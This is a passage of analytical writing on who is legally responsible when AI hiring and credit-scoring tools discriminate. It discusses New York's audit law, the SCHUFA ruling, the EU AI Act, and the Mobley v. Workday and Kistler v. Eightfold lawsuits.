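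The department has since gained more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has brought a general emphasis on enforcement from his earlier work at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is also developing a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers. These changes make fines for hiring tools more likely, but they don't show that the city has imposed any. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

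Even without fines, the law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools, since a recruiter working without them can also discriminate, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

### Whether audits fail or only weak rules do

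New York's experience could mean that audits don't work, because employers will always control the records and have a reason to hide bad results. Stricter rules might make matters worse, because an employer that feared the result could stop asking applicants about their race. The pymetrics researchers worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data. Even when an organisation cooperates, as Barcelona Activa did, auditors may still be unable to identify what caused a disparity.

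The other reading is that audits can work, but New York wrote weak rules and barely enforced them. The pymetrics data is the best evidence for this. The same recommendations pass the four-fifths test when positions are pooled, but show adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions when each is tested separately. The city's guidance appears to allow pooling. The comptroller's review also supports this reading, because its staff found many more problems in documents the city had already checked.

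Weak rules fit the evidence better as an explanation of why New York's audits found so little. Several of the defects in those rules have fairly simple remedies. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues would have employers send every audit to the enforcement agency for publication in one place, which would make missing or deleted reports easier to notice. The pymetrics researchers would require audits to report results for each position.

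Concealment is harder to fix. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would require employers to act on a bad result as well as publish it. But a fixed minimum would give vendors a reason to aim just above it, and employers a stronger reason to claim that they don't use a covered tool. An agency with the power and staff to inspect employers' software could check such claims. Wright and colleagues say the department has no power to start its own investigations under the present law.

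Better audits of individual employers would still miss systemic rejection. To find it, a regulator would need records from vendors that serve many employers, and a way to follow applicants across those employers without revealing their identities. The pymetrics researchers suggest that agencies use their existing powers to obtain such data, and that legislators consider giving independent researchers access, as the European Union does for very large online platforms.

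There is much less evidence on whether finding a disparity leads anyone to correct it. In Barcelona, the gender gap narrowed before the audit was published, with no recorded attempt to reduce it. In New York, nobody has comparable figures from before and after the law took effect, and employers that stopped using the tools no longer have to publish anything. To learn whether audits help applicants, a city would have to collect selection rates from the same employers for several years, including those that went back to screening by hand.

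## Whom the law holds responsible for the decision

New York's law makes employers measure disparities in hiring but doesn't require anyone to correct them. That duty must come from other laws, many of them older than language models. A law can attach duties to the output, such as a credit score, or to what someone does with it, such as refusing a loan. The choice matters because one company often produces the output while another makes the decision, and each can then say the other is responsible.

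### When a credit score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, sells scores that predict how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

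The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The question in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, was whether producing the score was already such a decision. The court applied three conditions:

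1. There has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its introductory text says that a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The court held that this was broad enough to include calculating a credit score.
2. The decision has to be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's score met this condition because the agency calculated it automatically from personal data.
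3. The decision has to affect the person significantly. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The score was therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars, calls the first step the least obvious and notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

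The ruling closed a gap in the right to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could have asked the bank to explain the logic behind it, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have owed her no explanation because it hadn't made the decision. Under the ruling, SCHUFA has to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. It may produce such a score only if the score is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must also be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

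The legal status of a score now depends on what its recipient does with it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same scores to two banks. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and the other refuses 60 after its staff have read the files. SCHUFA has probably made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants, but perhaps not about the second's. To know its duties, SCHUFA would need the banks' refusal figures, which are a form of override rate.

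This test makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a nominal reviewer. If a loan officer signs every refusal the score suggests, the score still counts as the decision. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, advise companies that the ruling applies where lenders rely heavily on such scores. The court ruled only on credit scores, but the same reasoning could cover a hiring vendor whose rankings recruiters almost always follow.

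### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies many systems by their intended use. Under Annex III, a system is "high-risk" if its purpose is, for example, to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help public bodies decide who gets essential benefits and services. A recruitment product built on a language model can therefore be subject to the duties for high-risk systems, while a product that suggests recipes using the same model is not.

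The intended use is the one that the supplier describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act calls this supplier the "provider", meaning the company that puts the finished system on the market. In hiring, this is usually the vendor. But if an employer takes a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold for recruitment and sets it up to rank applicants, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The Act then treats the employer as the provider and gives it the provider's duties.

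The main duties are divided as follows:

| | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identifies and reduces risks, checks training data for bias, and tests accuracy | Monitors the system in use and reports serious problems |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand and override it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Data and records | Builds in automatic logging | Feeds in relevant and representative data, as far as it controls the data, and keeps the logs for at least six months |
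| Information | Gives the deployer instructions that include the system's known limits | Tells people that the system plays a part in decisions about them, and explains its role in an adverse decision if they ask |

Public bodies, and companies that evaluate credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess how such a system would affect people's rights before first using it.

This division broadly follows what each company can know. The vendor can test the tool before anyone uses it, and the employer can see what happens afterwards. But the Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and none of the deployer's duties expressly requires it to compare how many men and women it selects. A vendor could fill this gap by calling for that comparison in its instructions, because the Act requires deployers to follow them.

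None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law.

### A tool that only summarises applications

Some systems escape the high-risk duties even though their use is on the list. Under Article 6(3), a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The article gives four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one:

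- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

No exemption is available if the system profiles people.

A vendor might sell a tool that condenses each job application to 60 words for a recruiter, who then chooses whom to interview. The tool's purpose is recruitment, so it is probably on the list. The vendor would argue that summarising is preparatory, since the tool doesn't score or recommend anyone. The Act's introductory text gives this argument some support, because its examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and text processing.

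An applicant could respond with the earlier résumé example, in which accurate summaries still led the recruiter to invite fewer women. A tool that produces such a gap has materially influenced the outcome, but whether this defeats the exemption depends on how courts read the article. Read literally, the article seems to exempt a tool that meets any one of the four conditions. On a stricter reading, a task that shapes the result is not merely preparatory. The stricter reading fits the exemption's purpose better, but a vendor has reason to prefer the literal one.

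The rule on profiling could settle some cases. The Act uses the GDPR's definition, under which profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. A summary that mentions "strong leadership potential" evaluates the applicant, while one that lists her jobs and dates hardly does. A tool that selects the experience most relevant to the vacancy falls in between, since the selection depends on what counts in the applicant's favour.

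The SCHUFA judgment concerned a different law, so it doesn't determine what "preparatory" means in the AI Act. But the court rejected the argument that a score lenders rely on heavily is only a preparatory act, and a summary can influence a busy recruiter in much the same way.

The vendor makes the first assessment before it sells the tool, when no employer yet has selection rates for it. It has to document its reasoning and give the documentation to the authorities on request. It could still test the tool on counterfactual pairs, as Rickman did with the care records, and an authority could reasonably be sceptical of a vendor that claimed the exemption without doing so. Without such tests, the Act could exempt the kind of output that readers find hardest to recognise as biased.

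### *Mobley v. Workday*

American discrimination law applies mainly to employers. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday tests whether the law also applies to a company that supplies screening software. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

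In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that federal laws on discrimination at work did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and let part of the case continue. Those laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. If an employer hands over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it is the employer's agent and can be liable for discrimination. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from people. An earlier court had held an outside benefits administrator liable for calculating pensions in a way that favoured men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

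Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to exclude everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who used the tool without knowing this wouldn't have intended to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover vendors, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. OQ faced a similar problem, because SCHUFA had the information but said it hadn't made the decision, and the company that did make it lacked the information.

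The ruling doesn't make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet is not liable, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the email service that delivers the rejections. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part in the decision, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

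A language model could fall on either side of this line. A model that picks 12 of 400 applicants does what Workday's tools allegedly do. But the provider of a general-purpose model could argue that it never agreed to take over anyone's hiring, especially if its terms require a qualified person to review the choice. A summarising tool is even harder to place, because it rejects nobody but shapes what the recruiter learns about each applicant more than a spreadsheet does.

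Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it screens applicants rather than finding them. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because the complaint contained no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She allowed Mobley's *disparate-impact* claims to proceed. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. This makes it the doctrine best suited to harm through use, which is often unintentional.

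A plaintiff has to identify a specific practice, show a significant disparity, and show that the practice caused it. At this early stage, Lin accepted Mobley's string of rejections as enough. Many employers in different industries had turned him down, and the common factor was Workday. She compared this to more than 100 similar applicants all failing at a single employer. Someone who examined only one of those employers would not have seen the pattern, as with the applicants whom pymetrics's models repeatedly rejected. But courts have to treat a plaintiff's allegations as true when deciding whether a case may continue, so the ruling doesn't establish that Workday's tools are biased.

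### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined.

On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's discrimination law, even if they lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its headquarters in the state, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* highlights another part of the ruling, in which Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable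 only if its customers were. She held that an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove a case against each employer first.

The June ruling also let a disability claim proceed. One plaintiff, who HR Dive reports has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That doesn't fully answer her claim, since a gap in work history that counts against an applicant as missing experience can be the result of an illness. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

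The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, as Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises both filings, the company makes these arguments:

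- It made none of the decisions. Recruiters at each employer did, so a court would have to examine every job separately.
- The plaintiffs challenge three features, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
- For most of the 15,000 people, nothing shows that the software ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
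- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others had disclosed didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it may seem. Most applications for a popular job fail with or without AI, so rejected applicants will report much the same experience everywhere. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers, ideally before and after an employer switched a feature on. But the plaintiffs would need people's ages to make that comparison, which is a weakness in their case. Missing data can distort a bias audit, and here it could prevent a group of applicants from proving its claim at all.

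Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 people would each have to sue separately (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few would do that over a job they might not have got anyway.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold* and the right to see a score

Two other job seekers, one of them Erin Kistler, sued Eightfold in January 2026. Its software predicts how well candidates suit a job. Their claim doesn't require them to prove bias because they rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law that regulates companies that compile reports on people.

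According to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold draws on profiles of more than a billion workers, gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 5, and filters out people with low scores before anyone reads their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly attaches labels such as "introvert" or "team player".

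The plaintiffs say this score is a *consumer report*. As Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* notes, the law defines the term broadly. It covers information about a person's character and personal characteristics as well as their credit, if a reporting agency supplies it for a purpose such as hiring. If the score qualifies, an employer needs the applicant's permission to obtain it and must show her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The company that produced it must show her what it holds about her and investigate anything she disputes.

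These duties apply whether or not the score is fair, so the plaintiffs don't need an employer's selection rates or any data on race and age. The National Law Review puts the damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so one violation for each of a million applicants would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. A vendor facing that risk has a strong reason to comply.

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argues that it sells software that employers use internally to analyse information from the applicants themselves, and that the FCRA does not cover this, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Much may depend on where the information comes from. Software that reads only the résumé an applicant sent resembles an employer's internal filing tool, but a vendor that adds facts gathered elsewhere looks much more like a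 credit bureau. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Eightfold used public professional information and its own datasets. Eightfold says that its data comes from candidates and customers, and denies scraping social media.

TechTarget's article argues that legislators, not judges applying a 1970 credit-reporting law, should decide what AI developers are responsible for. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) argues the opposite, that the law may already apply when software uses information from consumer reports to score or filter candidates. Both have a point, because Congress wasn't thinking of machine learning when it passed the law, but it did want people to be able to correct secret files that could lose them a job.

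Even if the plaintiffs win, a right to see and dispute a score would mostly help people whose information is wrong. Someone could find that her profile lists the wrong degree and have it corrected. But if the tool rates women lower than equally qualified men, she couldn't tell from her own score, because everything in her file would be true.

### Federal retreat and new state rules

In 2024, the US federal employment regulator filed a brief supporting Mobley's case, but government policy has since reversed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

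Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither an order nor a memo can repeal it. People can still sue over it, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* are doing. Once a plaintiff shows a disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The change in policy matters because an agency can demand an employer's records before anyone has proved anything, while a rejected applicant usually has to get a lawsuit past its first stages before seeing any data.

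States have moved in the other direction, though not all at the same pace:

- **California.** Since October 2025, the state's employment rules have expressly covered automated decision systems and required employers to keep the related records for four years. A company that has tested its tool for bias can use this in its defence. Mills also describes a bill, SB 947, that would stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers.
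- **Connecticut.** A law in force since 1 October 2026, SB 5, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Employers that announce mass layoffs also have to state whether AI contributed to them.
- **Colorado.** A 2024 law would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed it, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on notices, explanations and human review. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

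Of these rules, California's duty to keep records may help applicants most. Barcelona Activa's missing logs show how little anyone can establish without such records. With them, plaintiffs in California should find it easier to make the comparisons that the *Mobley* plaintiffs have struggled with. Connecticut's rule settles who is responsible but doesn't help an applicant find out what happened. Colorado's replacement gives individuals more information but drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, which would have applied even when nobody complained.

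### Whether the vendor or the deployer should answer for harm

Those who would hold vendors liable point out that a vendor knows how its tool works and can change it for every customer at once. An employer often can't learn how the tool ranks people, as the Barcelona audit found. If only employers were liable, each would have to discover the same fault separately, and a small company might never have enough data to do so. A vendor with thousands of customers could test the tool once and spread the cost among them.

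Vendors reply that they don't control how customers use their products. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a Workday spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). The employer writes the job requirements and decides how many people to interview and whether anyone reads the rejected applications. Each of these choices can affect which group loses out. A vendor held responsible for all of them might refuse to sell to careless customers, which would be welcome, but it might also demand intrusive access to every customer's hiring records or charge small employers more than they could afford.

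"Full control" can be an overstatement, since the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had it and still mostly followed biased recommendations. But that is also a reason to hold employers liable, because they decide how much time and authority their reviewers get. Blaming the software didn't work for the government in the humanities grants case either.

Comparing results across employers can help show where a disparity arose. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and at each one women pass at 0.7 times the rate of men. The most likely cause is something the employers share, probably the tool. If the ratio is instead close to 1 at nine employers and 0.7 at the tenth, which told the tool to exclude anyone with a career gap, that employer's instruction is probably at fault. Differences between the applicants could complicate both conclusions, but either comparison would be better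 evidence than the vendor's or the employer's own account. The vendor is usually the only company that holds results from all ten employers, so there is a good case for requiring it to keep them and give them to a court or regulator.

The law can hold both companies responsible. Lin's rulings make Workday answerable for its part in a rejection without releasing the employers from theirs, and the SCHUFA judgment adds duties for the agency without removing the bank's. Shared liability seems the better approach, because neither company can prevent all the harm alone. Its main danger is that each leaves the testing to the other. The vendor may assume that employers check their selection rates, while employers may assume that a product on sale to thousands of companies must already have passed such a check. Assigning specific tasks to each, as the AI Act does, reduces this danger if the tasks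 include comparing who was selected with who was not.
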